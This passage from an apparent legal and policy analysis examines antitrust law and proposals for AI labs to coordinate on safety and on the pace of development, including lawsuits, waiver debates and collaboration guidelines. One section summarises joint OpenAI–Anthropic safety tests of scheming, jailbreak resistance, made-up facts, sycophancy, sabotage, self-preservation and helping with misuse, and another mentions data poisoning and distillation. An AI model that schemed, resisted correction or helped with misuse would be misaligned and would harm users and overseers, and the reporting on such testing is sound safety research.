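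Only half of this objection applies to a waiver. A waiver creates no agency or queue, and companies can stay out of the resulting agreement. The argument about China still applies, because an agreement among American labs would not bind Chinese ones. Amodei responded in his September essay that a coordinated strategy could gain time without giving up the American lead. This depends on the size of the lead and the length of the slowdown, so his claim is more about a short delay than about pacing in general.

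On 15 September two Republican senators attacked the idea of antitrust exemptions for AI companies, even to help them discuss safety (remarks reposted in Mark 2026, *Smackdown for AI companies seeking 'antitrust exemption'*). *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender 2026) reports that on the same day Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill. The alarm that Amodei's essay helped to raise had therefore reached the Senate, but these senators wanted Congress to act on it rather than leave the task to the companies.

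In October the administration gave its bluntest reply, calling the companies' bid for an exemption "moat-digging". In business, a moat is whatever keeps competitors away from a profitable company, so the administration was accusing the labs of seeking protection from competition in the name of safety. This is a different complaint from the one about China. Sacks had warned that constraints would weaken the American industry, whereas labs digging a moat would expect a slowdown to strengthen them. Both could be true, since a pact might protect today's leaders from American newcomers and still help Chinese labs, but an official who relies on both arguments needs to explain how they fit together.

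The administration did accept part of Amodei's plan. Its White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed at the end of September, advocated steps similar to the embedded evaluators he proposed. Outside inspection does not require the labs to agree with one another on output, so the government could support it without an antitrust waiver.

### The exemption in the defence bill

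A narrower exemption had come closer to becoming law before the public argument began. Gold (2026) reported on 17 September, in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, that senators had secured an exemption for AI companies in the defence policy bill earlier in the year. Congress passes this bill every year, so members often attach measures to it that would struggle to pass on their own. Gold added that the effort had become more significant as the debate over AI safety grew.

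The attention was probably unwelcome. Few people outside Washington notice a narrow clause in a defence bill, but after 12 September even a narrow exemption for AI companies looked like an answer to the labs' request for a broad one. In mid-November antitrust experts were still debating whether the labs needed an exemption at all, which suggests that Congress had not granted one.

### The charge of self-interest

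Critics on the left made the case against the labs in more detail than the administration did. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) granted that Amodei sincerely believed in the danger, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to go public. Karpf wrote that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay" the offering. Karpf thought each part of the plan favoured Anthropic and that the company would revise any part that got in its way.

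Karpf's best argument is that the evaluators, on whom every pacing commitment would depend, would not be independent of the companies they assess. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors whom governments place inside banks. But the law requires banks to admit supervisors, whereas evaluators work in Anthropic's offices at its invitation. Evaluators who earn a fifth of what Anthropic's staff earn for similar work will sooner or later apply for jobs there. If they are paid as much as the staff, the money probably comes from the same investors. Karpf compared the arrangement to that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. A pact that relied on such evaluators would restrict output without a reliable check on whether companies kept their commitments.

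Karpf also cited former FTC chair Lina Khan, who had recently argued that the commission could do much more to hold the industry liable for harm caused by its products. On this view, the government already has powers over dangerous AI and should use them before giving up any of its powers over collusion.

Hanley and Rao reached a similar conclusion from competition policy. Hanley has worked for the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly think tank where Khan also worked. He and Rao dismissed the labs' request but did not object to safety talks as such, and they proposed a way to structure them as a stopgap "until real leadership arrives in Washington". They thus conceded that rivals may need to talk before the government is ready to regulate, but their proposal implies that the companies should not settle the terms themselves.

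Anthropic replies that it tries to make proposals that burden the leading labs and spare smaller ones. It supported California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the transparency of frontier developers, whose main duties apply to companies with revenue above $500 million. It has also asked the government to test the most advanced models more strictly than less advanced ones. If development were paced, Anthropic would prefer a limit that applied only to the very best models and let companies catching up continue at full speed. It argues that such a limit would hurt the leading labs' business.

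This is a serious answer to the usual charge that a large firm is asking for rules only large firms can afford, but it is less convincing when applied to a pact. Amodei's own essay said that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that pacing hurts them commercially. Each leading lab would give up some progress, but it would no longer fear that the others would overtake it in the meantime, and it could postpone some very expensive training runs. Cartel members benefit from the same mutual restraint. Companies catching up would gain ground until they reached the limit, and then would have to join the pact or break it.

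A restriction can be both necessary for safety and profitable for the labs that accept it. Evidence that labs would profit therefore does not show that their leaders are insincere. It also does not settle whether the public should want the restriction, though it does give the public a reason to want someone other than the labs to write it.

### What antitrust experts thought

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asked antitrust experts of varied politics how the law should treat rival AI firms that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. It offered them two answers, that existing principles could already distinguish genuine safety cooperation from a naked restraint, or that the firms needed an exemption or official guidance because such agreements are risky whatever their motive. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports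 that the most common response was to reject a formal exemption but welcome agency guidance.

The experts had different reasons for rejecting an exemption. One cited industries' long history of setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another expected Congress to write an incoherent rule and also wished they had more confidence in the current agencies. A third thought that developers' incentives had already proved untrustworthy and favored ex ante regulation, which would make the exemption question much less important. At least one respondent was willing to consider an exemption, fearing a slippery slope if labs coordinated explicitly without one.

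Respondents disagreed most sharply about whether courts could weigh safety at all. Several trusted the rule of reason to separate good agreements from bad ones. One replied that this would encourage judges to offset a loss of competition with a benefit unrelated to competition, which the Supreme Court's 1978 decision on professional engineers arguably forbids. This expert argued that if safety can justify a restraint, so can other social aims as they come into fashion. The same expert still preferred guidance to an exemption, because agencies can withdraw guidance more easily than Congress can repeal a statute.

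The Chamber did not publish the number of respondents or their names beside their answers, and its two options combined exemptions with guidance. The survey is therefore a better record of arguments than of how many experts hold each view. Guidance would help less with pacing AI development than the experts' enthusiasm suggests. Agencies can clarify how they will treat joint testing and answer companies' questions in business review letters, but a letter cannot make an agreement to restrict output lawful.

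### What existing law already protects

American law already contains several protections for cooperation between rivals. Most of them fall well short of a pacing agreement.

| Protection | What it covers | Would it cover a pacing agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| The *Noerr* doctrine, from a 1961 Supreme Court case | Rivals who jointly lobby the government, even for rules that would hurt competitors | No, but it protects a joint request for a waiver |
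| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Joint research, which courts must judge under the rule of reason; partners who notify the government risk only single damages | No; it generally excludes deals that restrict a partner's other research |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Exchanges of information about cyber threats, and help in dealing with them | No |
| Section 708 of the Defense Production Act | Agreements that the government has initiated and approved for national defence | Possibly |

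In March 2026 Felstead suggested in Lawfare, a website on national security law, that Congress could use the cybersecurity exemption as a model for safety cooperation. The exemption would suit warnings about dangerous capabilities, which resemble warnings about cyberattacks. It would be a poor model for limits on training, because it protects companies that share information, while a pacing agreement requires them to restrict their training.

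Section 708 is the most promising of the four. Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War, to direct industry towards military needs, and section 708 lets competing companies make "voluntary agreements" that serve national defence. The process has several stages:

- The president, or a Senate-confirmed official to whom the president has delegated the power, finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence or to preparations for it.
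- A delegated official obtains the attorney general's approval, which follows consultation with the FTC's chair, and only then opens talks with the companies.
- The official certifies in writing that the finished agreement is necessary.
- The attorney general, after consulting the FTC's chair again, finds in writing that no less anticompetitive agreement would reasonably achieve the purpose, and that doing without an agreement would not achieve it either.

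The agreement then lasts for up to five years unless the government renews it, and the Justice Department and the FTC monitor how the companies carry it out. In return, the participants gain a defence against civil and criminal cases under federal antitrust law and similar state laws. The defence covers negotiating the agreement and acting within its scope, but it fails if the plaintiff shows that the company acted in order to violate the antitrust laws.

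Unlike a promise from the agencies, this protection would also work against private plaintiffs and state attorneys general. Labs cannot obtain it for an agreement they began themselves, and it has no effect on European law. Constantin remarked that Europe had "nobody to ask" for a waiver like the one Amodei wanted.

It is uncertain whether a pacing agreement would qualify. The act's definition of national defence includes the protection of critical infrastructure, so a president who believed Amodei's warning about a botnet could probably make the required finding. But governments have mostly used section 708 to increase what industry supplies. They have used it for agreements on military shipping and, in 2020, on pandemic medical supplies. In May 2025 Trump ordered the energy department to seek such agreements among nuclear companies to secure fuel. An agreement to slow development would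 reverse the usual purpose, although nothing in the section's wording clearly requires an increase in output.

The attorney general's finding would be the harder test. The government would have to explain why evaluators in every lab and shared warnings, which restrict competition less than a limit on progress does, are not enough, and why it could not ask Congress for a binding rule. The process starts with the president, who in September saw no need for regulation. Section 708 could provide the legal form for a pacing agreement between labs, but only if the president also wanted one.

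### Anthropic slows down alone

Without a waiver, Anthropic acted alone. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had postponed the main training run of its next model until January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. He said no specific incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, and as an experiment it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

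In the same essay, Amodei outlined legislation based on five principles. Labs would have to assess the risks of their models, undergo tests and audits, and admit outside evaluators. The law would also limit how far AI could speed up its own development and how fast the frontier advanced. Labs that obeyed it would need no antitrust waiver. Amodei's account of the original plan had also shifted slightly. In September, companies were to coordinate among themselves with government support, but by November, democratic governments and industry were to "work together to govern the pace of AI". The legislation is closer to what his critics had asked for, though the outline still comes from a company that the law would regulate.

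The delay probably does little to slow the field, because Anthropic's smaller-scale research goes on and its rivals can keep training. As Felstead noted, Anthropic had admitted in its June essay that a pause by one lab would change which lab was ahead without starting the wider deliberation it thought was needed. The weakness of a one-lab pause is not a reason to prefer a private agreement to a public rule, since a statute could bind every lab, including one that refused to sign a pact.

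### The waiver and the three schools

All three schools would have advised refusing the waiver, so the refusal is weak evidence of which one guides American policy. The administration's stated reason is closest to the Chicago school, whose members would expect established firms to seek protection from the state and would see a pact on pace as a cartel. Hanley and Rao's argument is neo-Brandeisian, and an ordoliberal could agree with the expert who wanted ex ante regulation instead of an exemption. But the administration also had motives unrelated to competition theory. Sacks's objection was about China, and a government that wants American AI to advance quickly would have rejected a slowdown even if no rival firms had been involved. Republican distrust of the big technology companies would explain the senators' hostility equally well. A request on which the schools disagree, such as a waiver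 for small developers only, would be a clearer test, but the labs did not make one.

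## The subscribers' lawsuit against an alleged agreement to slow down

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei proposed coordinated pacing, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* as AI users in Florida and California. They hope to represent paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini nationwide. Their only claim is that the companies broke section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to slow improvements to their competing products. They want a jury trial, triple damages and an injunction ending the alleged agreement.

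The case is at an early stage. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) reports that by 3 October the plaintiffs had served all four companies, none had responded, and the court had not certified a class. The companies' responses were due in mid-October, and Magistrate Judge Nathanael Cousins is scheduled to hold the first case conference on 23 December.

### What the subscribers allege

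The Buist complaint relies on press reports and public statements. Stan found no secret emails or confession from a participant in it, though cartel cases often depend on such evidence. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer, the endorsements that Altman, Musk and Hassabis posted the same day as acceptance, and Lehane's remark about talks with rivals as confirmation. They also allege that company representatives had been meeting in a working group since July, when executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement. Meta's chief scientist also signed it, but the plaintiffs did not sue Meta, so they are evidently relying on more than signatures.

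The subscribers also argue that the request for a waiver proves the companies knew they were proposing to coordinate, and that Altman's decision not to wait for one proves intent. Altman's words were narrower. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) quotes him as saying, in a post about consistent safety requirements, that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption "to begin the work of providing this confidence".

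The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. They accept that each company may slow down on its own and that the companies may ask Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation or even an antitrust exemption. They object only to what they call a "shortcut", in which rivals restrain themselves collectively and no company has to answer for its own choices.

Subscription prices have not risen, so the plaintiffs claim a loss of quality at the same price, which they call a "quality-adjusted overcharge". They argue that subscribers pay for ongoing improvements as well as access to a company's best current models.

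### Whether four endorsements make an agreement

The companies will most likely begin by asking the judge to dismiss the case on the ground that the plaintiffs have not described an agreement. The plaintiffs in the leading precedent, *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), were also subscribers. They alleged that the regional telephone companies had agreed to stay out of one another's territories. One chief executive had told a newspaper that moving into a neighbour's area might "turn a quick dollar" but would not be right. The Supreme Court still threw the case out. It held that the facts in a complaint must make an agreement plausible, not merely conceivable, and that the former monopolists had reasons of their own to stay in their territories.

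Lower courts reach different results under this test. A New York judge permanently dismissed price-fixing claims against three makers of concrete additives because the buyers had not adequately alleged a conspiracy or even synchronised price increases, according to Law360's *Concrete Giants Duck Price-Fixing MDL Again, For Good*. An Illinois judge let a class action against cardboard manufacturers go ahead after the buyers described six price increases, as Law360's *Cardboard-Makers Can't Duck Price-Fixing Class Action* reports. Unlike most buyers, the Buist plaintiffs can point to a great deal of talk between rivals, but when they sued they could not point to any slowdown in products.

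The subscribers' best precedent is *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939). The manager of a Texas cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors, naming all eight in every letter, and asked them to impose minimum ticket prices on other cinemas. The distributors largely complied. Nobody proved that they had spoken to one another, but the Supreme Court found a conspiracy because each knew that the others had received the same request and that the plan would work only if all of them took part. Amodei's essay resembles those letters. Every rival could read it and see the others' replies, and coordinated pacing would achieve little unless the leading labs joined.

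The resemblance is incomplete because the distributors did what the letter asked, whereas the labs had only expressed support. Amodei had also written that coordination on pace would need government help, so an executive who endorsed the essay may have agreed only to seek permission. Altman's only definite commitment was to admit outside evaluators, which does not restrict anyone's output. Musk's reply, "Dario is right", could easily be an opinion about the danger.

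The private meetings are therefore more important than the posts. Lehane's remark helps the plaintiffs because competitors who meet and then announce similar views look more like conspirators than competitors who only announce them. But the companies may have met to discuss testing, and the plaintiffs need facts suggesting that they discussed speed. The case against SpaceXAI is the weakest because Lehane did not mention that company.

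If the judge refuses to dismiss the case, the plaintiffs can demand internal emails and release schedules, which would probably show whether the companies had an agreement. In a similar case in 2016, a federal judge in Washington let passengers pursue a claim that four airlines had agreed to limit the number of seats. The judge relied partly on executives' public praise of "capacity discipline". Two of the airlines later settled for a total of $60 million without admitting wrongdoing.

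The subscribers' claim would fail if there had been only an offer that nobody accepted, but the FTC might still pursue that offer. In 2006 the commission acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, whose chief executive had described on a call with analysts the terms on which the company would stop competing for a rival's customers. The FTC did not have to prove that the rival agreed. Private plaintiffs such as the subscribers cannot sue under the FTC Act.

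### Per se rule or rule of reason

If there was an agreement, the subscribers will want the judge to apply the per se rule, because then they would not have to argue about the agreement's benefits. Judges do not abandon the rule just because the companies also do business with each other. Law360's *Odor In The Court* reports that a New Jersey federal court applied it to alleged price fixing by fragrance makers that supplied one another with ingredients. Google's sales of computing power to Anthropic would not by themselves prevent the rule from applying.

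In an analysis published three months before the lawsuit, Felstead explains why labs would struggle to design a lawful pause. Felstead considers a pause possibly the most valuable form of safety cooperation, but also the most exposed to antitrust law. Hiring a common auditor makes a binding pause easier to defend, but one lab's failed test could still stop another lab's work.

Felstead adds that a pause could lead to years of litigation even if it might eventually survive in court, so fear of a lawsuit can prevent a pause that a court would have allowed. Buist is some evidence for this, because it was filed within a week of a proposal that contained no trigger for a pause, no date and no penalty for cheating.

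One reply to Felstead is that labs may not need to promise each other anything. American law lets a company watch its rivals and follow their lead. In 1993 the Supreme Court called such parallel behaviour "not in itself unlawful", even when it keeps prices high. A lab could announce a delay, let outside evaluators confirm it publicly, and see whether the others did the same. Anthropic's delay in November could have begun such a sequence. The method becomes riskier if a lab says it will slow down only when named rivals do, because that starts to look like the letter in *Interstate Circuit*. It is also fragile, since any lab can return to full speed without breaking a promise. It could plausibly produce a delay of weeks, but is unlikely to produce the extra year or two that Amodei wanted.

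Another reply is that frontier AI differs from the industries in which judges developed the per se rule. Felstead concedes that this argument may have merit, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people outside any transaction. A court might therefore be more lenient toward a pause triggered by independent tests and monitored by outsiders. Even then, it would apply the rule of reason, and the labs would still need a justification that the court accepts.

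### Safety as a defence

The main obstacle to a safety defence is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The Supreme Court called the society's appeal to public safety "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition produces better goods as well as lower prices, so a defendant could not argue that competition itself was the problem.

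The justices observed that cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all cause serious harm if badly made, and that exempting dangerous goods would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute". A lab would have to explain why AI differs from those products. The Court reasoned similarly in *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), when college sports authorities asked for leniency on the grounds that their limits on payments to athletes served social purposes. The justices unanimously told them to take that request to Congress.

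A more promising defence would present safety as a benefit to competition. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), dentists had restricted one another's advertising of discounts and quality. The Court thought the restrictions might improve the market by protecting patients from misleading claims they could not check, so it required a fuller analysis before they could be condemned. Buyers of AI cannot easily check a model's safety either. If labs agreed on common tests and published the results, customers could compare models and might buy more of them. A slowdown is harder to defend this way because it gives customers no new information and makes them all wait. Labs would have to show that customers want the delay, but if customers did, each lab could profit by delaying without an agreement.

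### Asking the government for help

The *Noerr* doctrine protects joint lobbying. It is often called *Noerr-Pennington* because the Supreme Court extended it in a second case, *Pennington*, in 1965. In *Noerr*, railways ran a publicity campaign to obtain laws that would hurt truckers. In *Pennington*, a miners' union and large coal companies lobbied for a higher minimum wage that small mines could not afford. The Court protected both efforts despite their anticompetitive aims, which is probably why the Buist plaintiffs say they do not object to a request for a waiver.

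The doctrine does not protect a restraint that the companies impose themselves. In 1990 the Court ruled on a boycott by Washington lawyers who represented poor defendants and had refused new cases until the city raised their fees. It held that the lawyers could lobby for higher fees but that the boycott was illegal, even though its purpose was to change the city's policy. By the same reasoning, the doctrine would not protect an agreement among labs to stop training until Congress passed a safety law.

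The jury may still hear about the waiver request. Under *Pennington*, judges may admit evidence of lawful lobbying when it helps show the purpose of other conduct. A judge could therefore let the subscribers cite the request as a sign that the labs understood the legal risk, but could not hold the labs liable for making it. The request is weak evidence of guilt, since a company that asks permission may intend to wait for it.

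### Proving harm and counting damages

Even under the per se rule, a private plaintiff has to prove an injury of their own. The subscribers concede that the alleged agreement has not yet affected any product on sale, since development takes months, but they argue that it has already changed the companies' incentives to invest and release models. This may be enough for an injunction, because the Clayton Act lets a court prevent "threatened loss or damage", but not for damages, which compensate for losses already suffered.

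Suppose the effect does appear. In an example with invented figures, ten million subscribers pay $20 a month, the labs jointly delay their next models by a month and a half, and the older models are worth 10 per cent less to subscribers than the new ones would have been.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fees paid during the delay | 10 million × $20 × 1.5 | $300 million |
| Value lost | 10% of $300 million | $30 million |
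| Damages after tripling | 3 × $30 million | $90 million |

The labs would also owe the plaintiffs' legal fees. Each lab is normally liable for the whole sum, and under a 1981 Supreme Court decision, a lab that pays more than its share cannot recover the excess from the others. A lab with relatively few subscribers would therefore have a strong reason to settle early.

Lawyers would fight over the 10 per cent figure. At 2 per cent, the total after tripling would be only $18 million. Technical measurements are of limited help. Felstead cites a finding by METR, which evaluates AI models, that the length of the software tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, a model from six weeks earlier would manage tasks about 23 per cent shorter. A programmer might notice the difference, but somebody who uses a chatbot to draft letters would lose nothing. This variation could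 also make it harder to treat all subscribers as one class.

The plaintiffs would also have to separate the effect of an agreement from everything else that slows a lab down. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks is close to the one in the example, but Amodei announced it as the company's own decision. If Anthropic would have delayed without an agreement, its subscribers have no claim for that delay.

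### A lawsuit to stop development altogether

Public Citizen, a consumer-advocacy group, and other nonprofits filed nearly the opposite case on 12 November. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), they want a court to block further development of the most advanced models, citing company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

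| | Subscribers' suit (Buist) | Public Citizen's suit |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, SpaceXAI | The same four and Meta |
| Law | Section 1 of the Sherman Act | California laws against unfair business practices |
| Alleged wrong | Labs agreed to develop AI too slowly | Labs are developing AI despite its dangers |
| Order sought | End the joint slowdown | Halt frontier development |

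Both groups of plaintiffs rely on the executives' statements about danger, but for different purposes. The nonprofits do not need to prove an agreement. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, not only anticompetitive ones. Private plaintiffs must have lost money or property to sue, but in 2023 the state's supreme court ruled that an organisation can meet this condition by diverting staff time to counter the practice. The law provides for injunctions and the return of money, but not damages.

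The bigger obstacle for Public Citizen is that judges may decline such cases when deciding them would require settling complex questions of economic policy. Whether to halt frontier AI is an extreme example of such a question, and an order against five American companies would not bind developers elsewhere.

If the judge in Public Citizen's suit orders the labs to stop, they will not have made an agreement with one another, so the Sherman Act is no obstacle. But if all five settled with Public Citizen by promising to slow down, subscribers could challenge the settlement as the agreement that Buist describes. The Supreme Court held in 2013 that a settlement between a drug maker and its would-be competitors can violate antitrust law.

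### What counts as harm to consumers

The subscribers' complaint fits easily within the consumer welfare standard, which covers quality and innovation as well as price. The standard does not count a slowdown's possible benefits to people who have never bought a subscription. If a joint delay prevented the botnet that Amodei feared, the standard would count that benefit only to the extent that customers valued it when they bought AI. Their purchases would understate that value, because a customer who switches to a more careful lab is still exposed to the models of careless ones.

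The same standard leaves out almost all of Public Citizen's concern. It treats cheap subscriptions and rapid improvement as signs of a healthy market, and a halt to development as an extreme restriction of output. A Chicago School lawyer would accept this omission and leave danger to bystanders to other laws, because judges have no common measure for weighing a catastrophe against a monthly fee. That is reasonable if another law deals with the danger, and Public Citizen's suit will test whether California's does.

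The Chicago school comes closest of the three to predicting the Buist complaint, which treats a pacing agreement as a cartel that harms consumers by giving them a worse product. But precedent gives plaintiffs' lawyers little choice of theory, and triple damages would attract them whatever their views on competition policy. The plaintiffs' lead attorney, Nick Rowley, sounded more like an ordoliberal or a neo-Brandeisian when he warned against leaving AI safety to private agreements between the world's most powerful companies. Public Citizen's request that a court decide the pace fits the neo-Brandeisian preference for public control, but it could equally reflect ordinary consumer-safety campaigning or frustration with an administration that had rejected regulation. A ruling on whether safety can justify a joint slowdown would be much better evidence of which school's ideas prevail in court.

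## Joint safety testing and the US guidelines on competitor collaboration

In the summer of 2025, a year before labs asked for permission to slow down together, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety tests on the other's models. Both published the results in late August, and OpenAI (2025) called it the first major exercise of its kind between labs.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tested

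OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The tests measured whether a model follows its developer's instructions when a user tries to override them, how well it resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round its safeguards), how often it makes up facts, and whether it schemes. The Claude models followed their developer's instructions slightly better than o3 did, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. They refused to answer the factual questions up to 70 per cent of the time, whereas o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made up more facts. Sonnet 4 and o3 did best on the scheming tests.

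Anthropic ran OpenAI's models through simulated scenarios involving misuse, flattery of the user, sabotage and self-preservation. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), no model appeared seriously misaligned, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to help with misuse, for example by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic found o3 better aligned than its own Claude Opus 4. Since that result favored a competitor, Anthropic was probably not using the exercise as advertising.

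The scores are a rough guide at best. OpenAI warned that each lab knows its own models much better than its rival's. Human testers had found some of OpenAI's test prompts by attacking its own models, so those prompts may have been easier for Claude to resist.

Both labs switched off some external safeguards for the tests, but each examined only models the other had already released. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggested that fear of antitrust scrutiny might explain this limit. This is conjecture, and a simpler explanation is that a lab has good commercial reasons to keep an unreleased model away from its closest competitor. The limit made the exercise legally safe. OpenAI reached the Claude models through the interface Anthropic sells to the public, so a well-equipped customer could have run many of the same tests.

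### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit, in 2023. Amazon and Meta have since joined, but SpaceXAI has not, and no startups are members. The Forum funds independent safety research, and in March 2025 it announced an agreement under which members share information about risks. Felstead notes that few details of the agreement are public. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *CEI Comments on Collaboration Guidelines Request for Information* quotes a Forum brief that lists vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks and the poisoning of training data, as a main category of information to share.

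In 2026 members also began to use the Forum against adversarial distillation, in which a developer uses deceptive accounts to collect a rival's outputs and trains its own model on them. The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, testified that such campaigns had helped cut the American lead over foreign models from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) cites an April Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exchanging information to detect distillation but were unsure how much they could lawfully share. Members went no further than detecting distillation, and in testimony quoted in Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Meserole said that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it" because of antitrust concerns.

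### The 2000 guidelines

For 24 years American companies in this position could consult the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, which the FTC and the Justice Department issued in April 2000. The guidelines did not bind courts or private plaintiffs. They told companies how the two agencies would analyze a joint project, and they described two "safety zones" in which the agencies would normally presume that a project was lawful:

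- The general zone covered projects whose participants together held no more than 20 per cent of each market that the project might affect.
- The research zone covered joint research if at least three other independently controlled research efforts could serve as close substitutes for it.

The general zone excluded agreements that were illegal per se, agreements the agencies would challenge without studying the market in detail, and projects that amounted to mergers. Outside the zones, the agencies promised to apply the rule of reason to restrictions that were reasonably necessary to a genuine joint project, even if courts would otherwise condemn them per se.

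Felstead doubts that either zone would have helped frontier labs. The largest labs' combined share would far exceed 20 per cent of almost any market for AI models. A research project between OpenAI and Anthropic might have qualified for the second zone, with Google, Meta and SpaceXAI as the three rival efforts. But if one of those three had joined, only two would have remained outside.

### Withdrawal and consultation

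The agencies withdrew the guidelines on 11 December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. The FTC, then under Lina Khan, approved the withdrawal by three votes to two. According to a law firm's memo on Mondaq, the agencies said the guidelines had not kept up with court decisions and relied on "outdated analytical methods". The agencies also thought the safety zones had no basis in the antitrust statutes and that the guidelines did not deal with technologies such as AI.

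Both Republican commissioners dissented. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Andrew Ferguson objected to dropping a longstanding policy so late in an administration, and Melissa Holyoak warned that businesses would be left "grasping in the dark". Neither agency offered a replacement, but they kept their 2014 statement that companies are unlikely to raise antitrust concerns by exchanging technical information about cyber threats.

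Ferguson later became the FTC's chairman. On 23 February 2026 the FTC and the Justice Department opened a joint consultation on new guidance, and Ferguson said that the previous leadership had acted "entirely out of spite and resentment". The agencies asked about algorithmic pricing, data sharing, joint licensing and cooperation over labour, with comments initially due by 24 April. The announcement did not mention AI safety, but several commenters raised it.

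The agencies do not appear to have published a replacement. In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described them as still revising the guidelines, and in mid-November the Chamber was still collecting experts' requests for guidance on AI safety. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that in September a senior American official thought enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

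### What the commenters wanted

Four submissions give a good idea of the range of proposals. Three come from free-market research groups and the fourth from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups.

| Submission | Would permit | Would forbid or leave unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| ICLE | Projects with up to 20% of a market, or 25% for research; sharing of technical cyber threats and anonymised data at any size | Agreements illegal per se; exchange of current prices, output, capacity or business plans |
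| Abbott (Mercatus Center) | Joint AI research, safety testing, standards and data-centre projects, with no limit on market share | Naked agreements on price, output, wages or customers; exclusion of rivals without a technical or investment reason |
| Competitive Enterprise Institute | Cooperation on AI safety and security, including faults such as made-up answers | The same conduct as Abbott |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Shared evaluation, open standards and warnings about misuse, mainly among startups | Any safe harbour for firms with market power in concentrated industries |

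ICLE cites the cross-evaluation as an example of cooperation limited by uncertainty, but its market-share thresholds would help smaller firms and do little for OpenAI and Anthropic. Three developers with 7 per cent of the market each would have too large a combined share (21 per cent) for the general zone but would qualify for ICLE's research zone. They could keep its protection for two years if the project's success pushed them over the limit. The leading labs could use only ICLE's two proposals that have no size limit. These would suit warnings about attacks on models better than shared access to an unreleased model, because ICLE would exclude information about a rival's plans.

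The proposals in Abbott (2026), *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*, would help the leading labs most. Abbott, a former general counsel of the FTC, argues that market shares are a poor guide in a fast-changing industry, and that mistaken suspicion does more harm than usual in such an industry because it may prevent inventions from ever appearing. This applies Easterbrook's argument about error costs to research. Abbott would accept common methods for attacking models in tests, shared formats for reporting incidents, and joint safety baselines, provided that safety is not a "pretext for cartelization". Abbott would also let companies buy electricity and develop data-centre sites together. That could ease the shortage of compute, but it could also give the largest buyers joint control over sites and power that smaller labs need.

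The Competitive Enterprise Institute wants a safe harbour partly so that governments will have less reason to regulate. It also argues that the 2014 cybersecurity statement is too narrow, because it was written for threat signatures and internet addresses and deals poorly with jailbreaks or poisoned data.

Andreessen Horowitz's *Response to the FTC and the DOJ’s Request for Comment* (2026) starts from the opposite concern, arguing that the loss of the guidelines hurt startups most because large companies can afford a lawyer's opinion on every project. Its safe harbours would therefore exclude companies with market power in a concentrated industry, whose projects would get an ordinary rule-of-reason analysis. It would also treat any exchange of future plans for prices, output or innovation as highly suspect. The cross-evaluation would probably remain lawful under this proposal, but without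 a presumption in its favour. The firm has an interest in rules that favour startups over larger rivals.

Just Security names other commenters who asked for guidance on AI security, including RAND and the Law Reform Institute, a group that drafts legislation. It names no neo-Brandeisian or consumer group, but its list includes only supporters of guidance. The closest substitute for a comment from such a group is the October article by Hanley and Rao, who accepted structured safety talks but opposed an exemption. The consultation may therefore have given the agencies a one-sided picture of how cooperation between large labs could go wrong.

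### Legal routes already open

In September the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs have more room to coordinate on safety than the debate about a waiver suggests. He points to several existing routes that offer different degrees of protection and oversight. The main routes outside the Defense Production Act have different gaps.

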